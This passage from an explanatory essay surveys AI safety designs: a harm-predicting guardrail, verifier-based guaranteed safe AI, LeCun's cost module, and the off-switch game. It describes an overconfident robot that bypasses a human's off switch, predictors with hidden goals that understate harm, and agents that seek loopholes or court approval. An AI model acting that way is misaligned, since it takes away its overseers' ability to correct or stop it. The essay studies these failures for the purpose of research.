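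People choose H and both limits. The paper leaves open how to define H, and says that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that an imperfect definition is enough here because H affects only the guardrail and the analysis. That argument is less reassuring if the guardrail screens a capable agent that looks for loopholes, a case the safety proof does not cover.

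H also influences training somewhat, because the design requires a minimum share of the training questions to be about H. This directs training toward the questions where accuracy matters most, without changing which answers are accurate. Mishra and colleagues' method of recalibrating risk scores near a treatment threshold does the same.

To keep the predictor from acquiring goals, its developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. A predictor rewarded for long-term accuracy could learn to make the world more predictable. The developers would also label most text as a claim that somebody made. For example, the predictor would learn "a user wrote that the server is safe", and would have to estimate separately whether the server is safe. This is meant to let it explain the goals and lies in human writing instead of imitating them. The paper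 gives requirements for this labelling but not a finished algorithm.

According to the paper's main theorem, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C · R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards this. It does not measure either number in a real system.

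The theorem is about hidden goals and does not cover mistakes due to limited data or computation. A predictor with no goals could still underestimate a risk, as the miscalibrated fire alarm did, and let a harmful action through. The guardrail also relies on the assumption that giving no answer is the safe default, which may be false in an emergency.

*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls. LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Fortin (2026) reports in *ALL IN 2026* that Canada and Germany will give LawZero up to $300 million.

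### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must or must not happen, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it violates it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

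The guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model". Suppose a warehouse robot moving at 1 metre per second detects a person 3 metres away and brakes steadily to a stop in one second, travelling half a metre. The specification requires it to stop before anyone reaches it. If people in the world model move at no more than 2 metres per second, a verifier can prove that the robot is safe, with half a metre to spare. But if someone runs towards the robot at 4 metres per second, it hits her while it is still moving. The proof is valid, but the world model it relies on is wrong about how fast people move.

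The same problem limits guarantees stated as probabilities. If the verifier proves that the risk is at most one in a billion when the model is correct, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the overall risk could be slightly more than 1%. Changing this figure substantially would require better evidence about the model, since a stronger proof would hardly affect it.

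*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that world models overstate what could happen where feasible. A model that allowed for people sprinting at 10 metres per second would cover the runner, but the robot would have to brake whenever anyone came within 10.5 metres, and in a busy warehouse it might never move. How much to overstate is partly a value judgement, as is the assumption in responsibility-sensitive safety that pedestrians will not jump out from behind parked vehicles.

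The paper also says that the world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification. For example, a model of moving bodies is enough to prove that a robot won't hit anyone, but if the owners later add a rule about exposing workers to fumes, they also need a model of the air. The first specification uses the word "person", so it is useful only if something in the model corresponds to people, which is the pointers problem again.

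*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models and build simplified, symbolic versions of them that a verifier can analyse. The agent would keep refining the model and look for departures from the specification. Refining the model could correct the assumption about walking speed once the robot had seen people run, but the proof would be wrong until then.

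### LeCun's cost module

LeCun's position paper (2022) proposed an architecture for autonomous agents. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the architecture's six modules, including perception, a world model, an actor that proposes actions, and a cost module. In LeCun's 2023 slides, the cost module computes the agent's "discomfort" and the actor looks for the sequence of actions with the best result.

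The cost module has two parts. Techopedia describes the first, the intrinsic cost, as a built-in measure of immediate discomfort that training cannot change. The second, the critic, learns to predict future costs. The agent's basic values are therefore fixed, but its predictions about which situations will turn out badly are beliefs that can be wrong.

Suppose a robot's intrinsic cost for a flat battery is 10, and going to the charger costs 1. If the robot keeps working, its battery has a 20% chance of running out, so the expected cost is 2 and it should recharge. But if its critic wrongly predicts a cost of 0.5, the robot keeps working, exactly as it would with an accurate critic and an intrinsic cost of 2.5. An engineer who inspected only the fixed intrinsic cost would miss the critic's error.

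The short-term memory module stores states and their costs. The configurator prepares perception, the world model and the cost for each task, so the task can affect what the agent notices. If the configurator adjusts perception to look for cups, a robot may overlook a cat on the floor and step on it, even if stepping on cats has a high cost.

Planning also makes errors in the world model more dangerous. Suppose the actor compares 1,000 plans. The world model correctly predicts a cost of 5 for 990 of them. The other 10 end in a collision with a cost of 100, but the model predicts a cost of 2. The model is right about 99% of the plans, but because the actor picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, it always chooses one of the 10 that the model gets wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly concludes that a model's predictive accuracy is not enough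 to show that a system using it is safe.

In the *JEPA-TTT* planning system, the frozen reward component kept working because the engineers also froze the encoder. An agent that keeps learning new concepts would need some other way to ensure that its frozen reward component still rewards the right things.

### The off-switch game

The first three designs assume that people can write down at least some of what they want. In an assistance game, the machine tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what it is, and learns about it from her behaviour.

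*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple case to study whether such a machine would let someone switch it off. A robot considering an action can take it at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0 to both of them.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −15. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. If she knows what she wants and never makes a mistake, she will allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot gains 4.5 by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot thinks the action could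 be either good or bad.

The robot waits because her decision gives it information. If it could not learn from her, it could replace its uncertainty with the average value of 2.5 and act at once.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. The table shows what three robots would do. The action is actually good for 70% of the people in her position, so only the middle robot is calibrated.

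| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value it expects from acting | Value it expects from waiting | What it does | Actual average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −12.5 | −0.45 | Switches itself off | 0 |
| 0.70 | 2.5 | 5.85 | Waits | 5.85 |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 8.90 | Acts at once | 2.5 |

The robot waits if its probability is between about 14% and 93%. Above that range, it expects to lose more from her mistakes than it gains from her knowledge, so it bypasses the off switch. All three robots have the same aim and model of her mistakes. They differ only in their beliefs about what she wants, and the overconfident robot is unsafe because of its belief.

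Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. Designers therefore can't make a robot safe just by maximizing its uncertainty. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified.

### A prior over values

When a robot is designed to be uncertain about what a person values, most of the value specification moves into the robot's beliefs. Its designers no longer have to write the person's utility function, but they do have to supply a prior, which is the probability of each possible utility function before the robot has observed her. They also need a model of how her behaviour depends on what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a company could base the prior on market research.

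This kind of belief is harder to check than a weather forecast. The company could ask customers afterwards whether they were glad the robot acted, but their answers would depend on what they knew about the results. The company would have no such answers for an action that no robot had ever taken.

The robot's model of her behaviour matters as much as its prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. If a robot wrongly treated an adult like the toddler and assumed her decisions were random, it would learn nothing from them. In the earlier example, waiting would then be worth only 1.25, and the robot would act at once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs about her utility and any pattern of mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice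 depends on only five statistics.

Her decision may also reflect what she knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. If she stops a robot from entering a room because she does not know the fire inside is out, she has not shown that she dislikes the plan. The robot has to separate her values from her beliefs, the same problem that observers of Savage's agents faced.

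### The learned-values objection

Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, argues that a highly capable system would have to learn its utilities from examples, probably with the same methods it uses to learn everything else. He thinks human values formed in a similar way. On his account, they are mostly concepts that people pick up from language and culture, so a conversation or a book can change them.

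Shard theory, a set of ideas about how reinforcement learning produces values, holds that rewards shape many separate influences on behaviour, each active in particular situations, and that the trained agent need not want the reward itself. Suppose an office robot earned rewards for bringing coffee, and an engineer changes the reward to favour tea. A robot with a planner that reads the reward function before each decision starts bringing tea immediately. But if the reward was only used to train a network, the robot keeps bringing coffee until it has had more training, which may also change what it believes about the office.

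Millidge's version of the objection leaves more room for separation, because engineers could store learned utilities in a separate network. He thinks engineers could then correct the utilities with new data, and that the utilities might carry over to new situations about as well as the system's other knowledge. But the utilities could drift with experience, and a planner would tend to find plans that the utilities score too highly.

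Bengio and his colleagues agree that training AI systems to imitate people or to earn rewards gives them goals that nobody specified, so they want to train a predictor differently from the start. The objection applies more strongly to their short-term plan, which adapts an existing language model as the guardrail. If that model has already learned to favour finishing tasks, its estimates of harm could be biased in the way that Claude Mythos 5's seem to have been.

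*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also argues that a predictor is unlikely to acquire a hidden goal by accident, because a theory containing 10 extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal starts out 1,024 times less probable. This argument is weaker for a predictor that learns from human writing. It has to represent goals anyway to predict what people do, so it might need few extra bits to adopt one.

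Guaranteed safe AI avoids some of the difficulty by checking what a system does, so the verifier does not need to find the values inside it. The specification still has to cover every kind of harm that matters. Assistance games are designed for cases where nobody can write the utility function, but they depend on the robot's basic aim being to serve the human. If that aim comes from training, the robot may have learned to win the human's approval instead.

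An inspector would have trouble ruling this out by watching the robot, and would have the same trouble with a predictor that is supposed to have no goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to certify from a system's answers that its training met their requirement. They also acknowledge that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in words.
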